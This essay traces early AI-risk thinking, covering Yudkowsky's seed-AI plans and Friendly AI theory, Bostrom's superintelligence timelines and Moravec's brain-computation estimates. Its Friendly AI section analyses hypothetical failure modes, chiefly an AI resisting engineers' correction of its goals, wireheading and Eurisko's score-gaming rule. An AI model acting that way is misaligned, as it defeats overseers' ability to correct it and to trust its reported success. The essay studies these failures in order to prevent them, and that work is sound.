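In 1998 Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a seed AI that would start out less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and would then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained one of the main components, the "domdule", or domain module, which would give the AI a feel for one subject. A domdule for computer programs would represent a program's parts, notice simple facts about them, understand what each part was for, and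 invent new code to meet a goal. He compared this domdule to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. Human programmers have no such organ for code, so he likened them to blind painters who fill in a picture dot by dot.

In the 1998 debate, Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Singularity Analysis* with a model of three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the available computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and so makes it more intelligent again, even if the hardware stays the same.

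The outcome then depends on whether the gains shrink, a question Good had passed over in 1965. If they shrink too quickly, the AI gets stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain is at least as large as the one before, the process continues, and he called the point where this begins the "Transcend Point". He had no measurements showing that any program could reach it.

Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be architecture, the program's overall plan. His evidence was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in game-playing and chip design. Eurisko could improve its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to handle new subjects. An AI that understood its own architecture could give itself new abilities, and Yudkowsky expected it to "go all the way". He admitted this was "just a guess".

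Yudkowsky strengthened More's objection before answering it. Humans all have roughly the same level of intelligence, he noted, and perhaps that level is a barrier for every kind of mind. His own "Algernon's Law", announced alongside the 1996 essay, seemed to support this because it held that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He answered that genes and a low-level growth process, not humans themselves, wire the human brain. Neither has human intelligence, so the human level is poor evidence of where a self-rewriting program would stop.

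He also thought that a machine with every human ability would be more than human. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the chess computer Deep Blue inside his head. If Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a certain square, he would have examined a million moves within a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky's treatment of hardware implies, oddly, that worse programming could produce a more sudden jump in intelligence. The first seed AI might be so clumsily written that it needs a hundred times the power of a human brain to match a person. Once it becomes as efficient as the brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1 per cent of its hardware, and the other 99 per cent is free for further growth. If the programmers do better than evolution, and the AI matches a person with a tenth of the brain's power, it may stay at that level until faster computers arrive, which Yudkowsky thought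 would take at most ten years. His best guess was that the AI would stall somewhere below human intelligence and then rapidly pass it in "a sharp snap upwards".

### The Singularitarians

On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for people who wanted to act, to be launched on 11 April (*LIST*, 1999). (The list's charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", evidently a slip, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday.) He reported three complaints about the Extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the means to do it, and too many posts were poor. He would approve each new subscriber himself, but would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who was mildly interested because, he wrote, Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money.

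The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but had to take longer discussions to the Extropians list. This was reasonable for a list about practical work, but it also let the people most eager to build a superintelligence plan it where they were not supposed to discuss whether they should.

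In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everybody else behind. The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, so parts of it may be later than the original of 1 January 2000.

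The 1998 steps gave a reason to build a superintelligence eventually, but no reason to do so soon. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for hurrying in the *Principles*. About 150,000 people die every day, or about 55 million a year, and he believed that a superintelligence might end death. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He also expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short global war. He thought somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he wanted the superintelligence to come first because intelligence, at least, "can have conscience".

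Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of slowing nanotechnology down. He thought that regulation in the Western democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would move on to AI. Some transhumanists believed that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that AI would exterminate humanity. He argued that if they and the supporters of AI tried to suppress each other's technology, both would lose.

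Yudkowsky's two main reasons for speed depend on the premise he later rejected. A superintelligence would save 55 million lives a year only if its goals included saving them, and reaching superintelligence before the superweapon is built is no help if the superintelligence kills everyone. His case against bans does not need the premise, but it supports only leaving research alone, not speeding it up.

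By the time of the revised text, Yudkowsky was no longer sure of the premise that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought it was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He nevertheless argued that even creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

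### The Plan to Singularity

On the same New Year's Day, in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky announced the *Plan*, a 403-kilobyte document on how to reach superintelligence. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote, though in the *Plan* itself he called 2005 preferable. He missed the target, but it was less naive than it looks, because he presented these dates as deadlines for reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived and explicitly not as the most likely outcome.

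Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any project with realistic funding to build, so he planned for outsiders to do most of the work. Volunteers would develop the basic software as open source, with code that anyone could freely use and improve. They could begin with Flare, a programming language designed to make programs easy for an AI to read and annotate. "Chrystalyn", a cut-down version of the seed AI, would accompany Flare and help programmers find bugs and move code between systems. Businesses would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow around it as one had around the free operating system Linux.

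Later versions would share what they learned through a "Planetary AI Pool". After a few years, the AIs would understand programs well enough to translate any program, including their own, into fast machine code. A well-funded team would then turn the best version into "Elisson", the full seed AI of the 1998 design, and run it on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky had neither programmers nor money, so he sensibly planned for the early stages to attract both for the later ones. But not even the first stage existed. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware". Chrystalyn was "simply an idea".

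Yudkowsky did include some precautions. The second major version of the AI would need an interim goal system in case the shared pool produced a surprise. The third would have almost all the safeguards he would want in a real AI, because by then a Singularity might start by accident.

Yudkowsky planned for a nonprofit Singularity Institute to coordinate the effort. He expected to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff after a large donation or some grants. He thought a group of this size could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time, but perhaps not by 2010. The final run on supercomputers would need much more money. He hoped to get it from Silicon Valley millionaires, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically receive 80 per cent of their income from a few large donors.

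He also planned for opposition. He had once meant to run the final program across the internet, but dropped the idea because it would be too tempting a target for regulators. He advised the project to keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI altogether, he thought the programmers might have to work in secret and submit their code anonymously.

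### The founding of the Singularity Institute

The institute came before the rest of the plan. It grew out of a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, and that July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded its early work. Its original aim was to build an AI. It later became MIRI and spent years warning about AI.

In a note added to the *Plan* after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky declared much of the document obsolete. The institute did not intend to work in the open and might not need to create an AI industry. A private team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky now thought the job might take fewer resources than he had supposed, but he kept the longer route through Flare and Chrystalyn as a fallback.

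## Bostrom, the World Transhumanist Association and a date for superintelligence, 1997–2000

Nick Bostrom was trying to bring transhumanism into universities, while Yudkowsky planned to build a superintelligence outside them. As a teenager, Bostrom had left school to study at home, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). He took degrees in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, then studied physics and computational neuroscience, and joined the Extropians in the 1990s. By 1997 he was a philosopher at the London School of Economics, where he received his PhD in 2000.

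In October 1997 Bostrom announced a website for academic writing on transhumanism. *Foundations of Transhumanism* (Bostrom, 1997) describes a student who wants to write her master's thesis on the subject but cannot convince her professors that it is more than science fiction. Several people in that position had contacted him. He had little to offer them, so he filled some gaps on the site with short papers of his own. He also linked to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, while admitting that such works were "not really academic".

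In "Predictions from Philosophy?" (1997), subtitled "How philosophers could make themselves useful", Bostrom proposed a kind of philosophy that aims at prediction. Rapid technological change had made some large questions about the future urgent, and he thought philosophers could help answer them. Philosophers are trained to find hidden assumptions in arguments, which is useful when nobody can test a prediction by experiment. They still need facts from other fields, and when Bostrom tried to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, he took nearly all his premises from neuroscience and computer engineering.

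### A politically neutral association

On 2 February 1998 Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) on the Extropians list. The mission statement in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) gives the WTA's aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The founders promised to make the public more aware of the benefits, "but also the risks", of the technologies they hoped for. Membership was free, and Bostrom was still looking for volunteers to build the website and design a logo.

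His co-founder, David Pearce, was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much happiness they produce. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) described Pearce's hope that drugs and gene therapy would one day replace all unpleasant experience with degrees of pleasure. Socialists and libertarians could both share that hope, and the founders wanted both in the WTA. In his 2005 history, Bostrom wrote that the WTA was for transhumanists "across the political spectrum". He also wanted a more mature transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

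The Extropians had made the free-market idea of spontaneous order one of their principles. The WTA's draft principles, which Bostrom posted in March 1998, stated that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom, but that transhumanism "in itself is politically neutral". The Extropians' welcome message had also warned newcomers against debating the basics, whereas Bostrom (1999) told the list in *The FAQ is completed!* that some objections to transhumanism pointed to genuine problems. He thought transhumanists should be grateful for these objections and change their views in response.

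The WTA was not a breakaway group, though. Max More commented on its draft principles and contributed ideas to its FAQ, and Bostrom made his announcements on the Extropians' mailing list.

### The journal and Moravec's estimate

The WTA sought academic standing mainly through the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The first issue appeared in March 1998 with a paper by Moravec, as Bostrom told the list in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998). The journal grew slowly. In October 1998, *WTA Update 2* reported that it had published its second paper, Hanson's article on whether a singularity was near, and that Hal Finney had joined the editorial board. The journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank founded in 2004, took over as its publisher.

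Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, looked for a part of the brain whose work programmers already knew how to imitate. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots could already pick out edges and movement in video images. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and reasoned in four steps:

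1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

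The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS. But Moravec thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He instead based his date on when $1,000 would buy enough computing power, which he expected in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program would need about 16,000 instructions for each, so a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match it at chess. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he counted this as support for his estimate. The support is very weak, because nobody had measured that fraction.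 If Moravec's figure for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have said that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

Moravec also argued that AI had disappointed because its computers were too slow. Shrinking budgets cancelled out falling computer prices, so from 1960 to 1990 AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect. Once researchers had faster machines, programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across country.

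The journal published readers' comments with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those areas needed fast machines. These researchers had chosen problems they thought were hard because a program had to know a lot, and Hanson said Moravec had given no reason to expect faster hardware to help with those.

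Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, one shouldn't fire most AI researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers have enough computing power by year 14. He did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. This was a large concession, because it meant that progress depended on how many experiments people ran as well as on the speed of their machines.

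Sandberg, in the same *Peer Commentary*, doubted that the retina was a good guide because it is flat and very regular, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. On that basis it would need 1 million to 10 million MIPS, well below Moravec's figure. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but this was apparently a slip. His separate estimate, based on the links between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

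Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, a gap that about 13 doublings of computer power would close. At the rates people then expected, that would take 13 to 20 years. Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution could as easily build two small neurons as one large one.

### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the lower of two estimates. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. For his higher estimate he imagined simulating every neuron individually. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections that carry signals between neurons. He assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse and 5 bits of information in each signal:

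10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher, but it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the brain's background noise. A program that reproduced what a group of 1,000 neurons achieves could leave out most of that activity. He saw no reason to think the retina was more wasteful than the cortex, since evolution had probably optimised simple tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought.

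The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that this figure would double every 12 or 18 months, in line with the trend known as Moore's law, and arrived at these dates:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | about 6 | 2004 | 2008 |
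| High, from synapses | about 10¹⁷ | about 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

(The later dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷.) These dates were for the world's best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use equally powerful machines.

Large errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly change these dates. Bostrom calculated that a tenfold increase in the high estimate would add only three to five years. But this holds only while computing power keeps doubling, and he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, which is earlier than all his dates for the high estimate.

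He also recognised a difficulty with the low estimate. The figure of 10¹⁴ operations assumes that programmers already know how to replace a thousand neurons with a short piece of code. If they can learn this only by building a whole artificial brain, they cannot use the shorter code to build that first brain.

### Copying the brain's way of learning

Hardware was the easier half of the argument. For the software, Bostrom proposed to find out how the brain learns, build an artificial network that learns the same way, and raise it like a child, using cameras, microphones and robot limbs. This plan would be hopeless if every human ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, so he collected evidence that the cortex is more flexible than that.

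In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. Bostrom added that human intelligence evolved quickly, which left little time for detailed content to evolve in the new parts of the brain. He concluded that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists might know enough to copy them by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess".

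The ferret experiments showed that one region of cortex can take over another's work, but not that the rules are simple or that anyone was close to finding them. The rewired cortex was also still part of an evolved brain. Whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no human-level language. Bostrom answered that some small difference probably explained this, but he could not say what it was.

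Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by working backwards from its errors, would scale beyond a few thousand neurons. He had more hope for learning rules closer to biology, but AI laboratories later used backpropagation to train far larger networks.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after AI reached human level. He argued that even if nobody improved the program, a computer twice as fast would let it think twice as fast, and that a skill learned by one AI could be copied to another. His argument was more cautious than that of Yudkowsky, who expected the step to take between an hour and a year. At Bostrom's slower rate, with speed doubling every 18 months, an AI would need seven and a half years to become 32 times as fast.

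### Four postscripts

Bostrom added postscripts to the paper in October 1998 and August 2000, reporting that hardware was on or ahead of schedule. In another postscript, in October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. Supercomputers had doubled in power about every 12 or 13 months since 1997, close to the faster of the two rates Bostrom had assumed. He also wrote that "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence" seemed to have occurred.

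A machine with the estimated power of a brain now existed, but nobody knew what program to run on it. Hardware and software, which Moravec had treated as nearly one problem, were separate. This does not refute the paper, since Bostrom had allowed until 2012 for the software and ten years for laboratories to catch up with the supercomputers. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, had warned in the 1998 *Peer Commentary* that speed was "just one necessary condition". He recalled the "5th generation" AI project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had achieved little.

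Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a program does not have to work as the brain does. It might need much less power than the estimate or, if it is poorly designed, much more. The high estimate was not a firm ceiling either. The 2005 postscript describes Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a small column of cortex in fine detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly a hundred times Bostrom's high figure. The estimates could still weaken the objection that computers were far too slow for human-level intelligence and would long remain so. That objection was common in the 1990s and Bostrom was right to attack it, but answering it did not show when superintelligence would arrive.

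Bostrom came close to saying so himself in the last postscript, from March 2008, where he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately because somebody could also make a case against. He put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent. He had already made a looser claim in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* in 2003, that there was a "substantial probability" of machines outsmarting people within 50 years.

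### What the WTA said about the danger

Near the end of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom asked whether people would want to build a superintelligence. He granted that it might threaten human survival, and that experts disagreed about whether programmers could guarantee that it would be obedient or even harmless. He expected people to build it if programmers could guarantee this, and wrote that even if they could not, such intellects "will probably be created nevertheless", because profit, curiosity and ideology would make any attempt at a ban fail, and because some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced human beings.

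He offered this as a prediction and drew no advice from it. In the debate on Vinge's essay that year, he thought a superintelligence would get harmful goals by accident only through a serious mistake. These two opinions are hard to reconcile, because builders who rush ahead for profit without any guarantee of safety are the people most likely to make a serious mistake.

The WTA's official documents were vaguer. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), the draft of 27 March, says in the fifth of its seven points that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" prevented the benefits of technology, or if intelligent life died out through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". The draft does not name superintelligence as a possible cause. It mentions artificial minds only in the first point, which lists their limitations, along with ageing and suffering, among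 the things that technology might overcome.

By 8 April the text had become the *Transhumanist Declaration*, though Bostrom (1998) expected further revisions. The WTA, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a new version in March 2009. Its opening is more guarded. The 1998 draft began by stating that humanity "will be radically changed by technology", whereas the 2009 text says only that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected". The 2009 text also replaces the "feasibility of redesigning the human condition" with the "possibility of broadening human potential".

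The FAQ was much more direct about AI. On 4 August 1998 Bostrom posted a draft answer to the question "What is superintelligence?". He wrote that the big question was how to make it likely that superintelligences would "benefit humans rather than harm them" (Bostrom, 1998, *FAQ*). He thought this "may be the most important task the human species will ever face", and that AI researchers could not manage it alone. He wanted economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to start thinking about it before the machines arrived.

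That is close to a founding statement for AI safety, but the answer doesn't explain how the harm might come about. Bostrom also repeated Good's line about the last invention but, as he later did in his history of transhumanism, left out the proviso that the machine be docile. His final paragraph moves on to how transhumanists hope to become superintelligences themselves. He announced the finished FAQ in February 1999. It was more than 15,000 words long, and at least 50 people had contributed to it.

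In October 1998, Hanson proposed in *Defining Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998) to define a transhumanist as someone who expects technology to make our descendants no longer human in many ways, whether or not that is welcome. He then asked where the people were who believed such a change was coming "and think that is a terrible thing".

Bostrom's essay *What is Transhumanism?* lists superintelligent machines and the extinction of intelligent life as separate prospects, and his example of a technology that might cause extinction is nanotechnology in the hands of terrorists. In a postscript of September 2001, he wrote that the main task in 1998 had been to make people aware of what might be coming, and that he was now paying more attention to "the obstacles and downsides". Planning to minimise the risks of destructive technology had become "a central concern", and his example was still nanotechnology.

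## Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's change of mind, 2000–2004

Less than a year after Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence, he published a book-length study of how to stop one from harming people. In 1998 he had wanted to let the machine choose its own goals. In June 2001 he still disliked fixed goals, but he now thought that programmers had to give the AI a starting point, and that the future of humanity depended on whether they got it right.

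In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans to any level beyond human ability. He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also borrowed an engineer's idea of caution. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky therefore designed for an AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours and has its own nanotechnology, which he thought was the most likely case anyway, and in which the programmers would have to avoid every error they could not undo.

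Drexler praised the study. So did the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later disputed parts of the theory with Yudkowsky.

### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky illustrated the design with an AI that directs a city's traffic. The AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will help achieve another goal. If its supergoal is to help people, shorter queues are a subgoal, and a new set of traffic lights is a subgoal of shorter queues. A subgoal's value is the value of the goal above it multiplied by the chance that it will achieve that goal. To use made-up numbers, if shorter queues are worth 10 and the lights have an 80 per cent chance of shortening them, the lights are worth 8. If a survey then lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, the lights are worth 1 and the AI will probably drop them.

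Programmers can do great damage by confusing the two kinds of goal. Yudkowsky warned that a traffic controller with short queues as its supergoal might start running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. It would be a controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic. The engineers wanted short queues for the sake of the people in them, but didn't include that reason in the machine's goals.

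He called this kind of failure a "subgoal stomp". In the version he heard most often, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers to do the calculation, killing everyone. He thought this could happen if the AI did not look far enough ahead, or if programmers made the proof a supergoal, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". For the first case, he proposed simple alarms, such as a check on how many grams of matter an action would affect, so that the AI would think much harder about large actions.

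Yudkowsky was too confident here. He argued that if such mistakes were a serious problem, programmers would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory and have time to react. But he was also designing for an AI that might go from modest ability to superintelligence in hours. Programmers would get a warning only if the mistakes appeared before that rise began, and some mistakes may appear only once a machine is powerful enough to make them.

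### Why the controller would not bear a grudge

People often imagined that a machine given a job would come to resent the work. Yudkowsky thought they were projecting their own minds onto it. If a man who hated technology attacked an AI that controlled city traffic by pulling out a gigabyte of its memory, the AI would notice that it had too little memory left to model traffic. To take offence, it would also have to work out that he was attacking the AI itself and not its memory chips or the city's roads, and a young AI might have no concept of a self that someone can insult.

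Humans hit back without thinking because, among their ancestors, people who hit back suffered fewer attacks. Evolution built the reflex out of many interacting parts, and Yudkowsky argued that such machinery does not appear in a program unless somebody puts it there. He said the same of selfishness, calling it "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". An AI that simply wants people to get home on time does not have to suppress wishes of its own, as a person forced to serve others does. This is a good answer to Wiener's worry about servants who are both intelligent and obedient.

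The argument is strongest for a mind that programmers write by hand. If they instead bred AIs by making them compete with one another, or trained them to copy people, the AIs might acquire some of the grudges too. Yudkowsky considered breeding and replied that it would produce human politics only if programmers recreated the social life of early humans. He thought this could not happen by accident and would be enormously reckless to do on purpose, but he could not promise that nobody would try.

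An AI can also resist people without resenting them. The controller tries to recover its gigabyte of memory because it needs the memory for its work. Yudkowsky recognised that almost any goal gives an AI reason to become more effective, keep itself running and protect its existing goals. He called such aims "convergent subgoals".

### Treating goals as evidence

Suppose the controller has three supergoals, short queues, few accidents and punctual buses, and the engineers decide to delete the one about buses. The AI predicts that its future self will work for only two of its three present goals if it allows the change, but for all three if it prevents it. An AI that is certain of its goals will therefore try to stop the engineers, even if they have realised that the bus goal was a mistake.

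Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics". The AI treats its stated goals as an attempt to describe something outside itself, and treats what the programmers say as evidence about what that something is. He distinguished three ways in which an AI might represent its purpose, which for the traffic controller would be:

1. "Achieve whatever my memory holds under the heading 'good traffic'." The AI can succeed by replacing what is under the heading with something easier.
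2. "Achieve short queues, few accidents and punctual buses." The AI gains nothing by rewriting the heading, but it will resist correction.
3. "Achieve the thing that 'short queues, few accidents and punctual buses' is an attempt to describe." The AI has a reason to welcome corrections, because they help it to find out what that thing is.

He worked through the arithmetic for an unspecified action, which here can be a plan to give pedestrians less time to cross. At the start the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the plan is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, divided according to what a programmer would say about the plan:

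| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The plan is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the plan is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so its confidence in the plan drops from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence rises to about 95 per cent, since programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad plan than a good one.

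An AI that reasons like this should also ask before it acts. Yudkowsky wrote several imaginary dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In one version the AI readily accepts that it has misunderstood, but by then it has transformed the Midwest. Only the AI in the last version spends a few seconds considering that it might be wrong, and checks with the programmer first.

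Replacing what is under the heading is a case of "wireheading", a word that comes from running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Lenat had found something similar in Eurisko, where one rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. He moved some of the code to a place that the program could not alter. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI but not for one that had to redesign all of itself.

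Some people believed that every intelligent machine would end up wireheading, because whatever signal marks its success must be its real goal. Yudkowsky answered that an AI uses its present goals to choose between futures. If a traffic-control AI's goal is clear streets, and it foresees setting its count of waiting cars to zero while the real cars sit in a jam, it will rate that future as a failure, a reaction Yudkowsky put as "Uh oh".

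The answer is correct for an AI that wants clear streets but does not help with one that wants a low count. The engineers may find it hard to know which they have built, because the two behave alike until the AI can tamper with the count. A similar problem affects the programmers' advice. In another dialogue, the AI concludes that its real purpose is to satisfy the programmer and offers to rewire his brain. Yudkowsky warned that merely attaching probabilities to goals would not prevent this, because the goals might become stand-ins for whatever events change the probabilities. He explained how a Friendly AI ought to think about its purpose, but he had no program that thought that way.

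### Errors in the making of the AI

The AI trusts its programmers partly because they told it to, and Yudkowsky saw that this was circular. If the AI has any independent reason to suspect them of lying, nothing they type can remove the suspicion, since liars would type the same thing.

Yudkowsky looked for a firmer basis in the history of how the AI came to exist, and called the result "causal validity semantics". If an engineer means to set a green light to 30 seconds but types 300, the program contains something she never intended. A burst of radiation that changes one digit in the memory has the same result. Yudkowsky called these "extraneous causes" and wanted the AI to undo their effects. He extended the idea to far larger errors. If the engineers had misunderstood what a city needs, or if his whole theory of Friendly AI was wrong, he wanted the AI to be able to rewrite itself as they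 should have written it.

This was based on a rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". A bug does not become part of the AI's purpose just because it is in the code. The rule also protects against an AI that decides human morality is worthless and looks for a better purpose. Its sense of purpose came from human beings, so if human thinking about purposes is worthless, the AI's thinking is too.

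Yudkowsky noticed that the rule would invalidate everything. The causes of the AI run back through its programmers to evolution and the Big Bang, and nothing in the early universe was morally valid, so by this rule nothing later could be valid either. He replied that such a rule would also invalidate itself, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

A more practical difficulty is that the AI needs some way to tell an error from an intention. Three hundred seconds is an obvious slip, but the engineers may sincerely care more about drivers than about pedestrians, and it is unclear whether the AI should correct that preference or obey it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what the engineers would have decided if their reasoning had been free of faults. But the AI must use the standards they gave it to judge what counts as a fault. He hoped that, with enough good material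 to start from, every competent team's AI would correct itself until it reached the same result. He did not prove this, and he called his conclusion "very tentative".

### Two accounts of the reversal

Yudkowsky explained in a footnote to the 2001 study why he had left his old position. For at least a year or two he had relied entirely on the possibility that morality is objective and that a superintelligence would discover it. Then he realised that even if such a morality existed, a machine that started with nothing might be unable to find it. The search might need "a certain amount of seed content", which somebody would have to choose. This removed the main support for his 1998 argument, in which the superintelligence's initial goals did not matter. After accepting this, he could also accept that there might be no objective morality, and he concluded that human purposes would be worth something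 even then.

He had by then also set out why most goals lead to disaster. Consider a traffic controller whose only goal is to predict traffic as accurately as possible:

1. More computers would improve its predictions, even if only in the tenth decimal place.
2. It can make computers out of any matter, including the city and the people in it.
3. Its goal mentions only predictions, so nothing in the goal counts against using the people.
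4. If it becomes powerful enough, it will therefore use them.

The same reasoning works for almost any goal that extra resources would serve, however harmless the goal sounds. Yudkowsky listed converting human bodies into computing material among the convergent subgoals to avoid. But an AI that can finish its task permanently has no use for resources afterward, and an AI that cares about people has a reason to leave them alone. Programmers have to build in that care, though, and a machine without it would not develop it by becoming more intelligent.

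Yudkowsky remembered the change differently in a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, which included *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that his old views had collapsed in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and understood what they would have done. He gave much of the credit to the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the world towards results that score highly by some measure. Natural selection is one example, and it operates without moral judgement. A superintelligence could be another, with no part that evaluates whether the measure itself is good. It might learn all about human morality and use the knowledge only to predict what people will do.

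In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky describes his 2001 work as a contingency plan in case life turned out to have no objective meaning. He says he added this plan to his old strategy without admitting that he had been wrong. That account conflicts with the 2001 study itself, in which he wrote openly of "my own philosophical transition from objective morality to Friendliness". The study is better evidence of what he believed at the time, and he conceded in 2008 that he was unsure of the order of these events and even the years.

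His later account is more convincing about what had not yet changed. In 2001 he was still in a hurry, and was willing to go ahead with an AI that might fail if the extra safety from waiting was small compared with the danger of a war fought with nanotechnology or germs. He still opposed regulation and the abandonment of dangerous technologies, preferring selective support for the safer ones, which resembles what Bostrom would call differential technological development. He also wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", and expected his design to tolerate far more programming errors than anyone would make.

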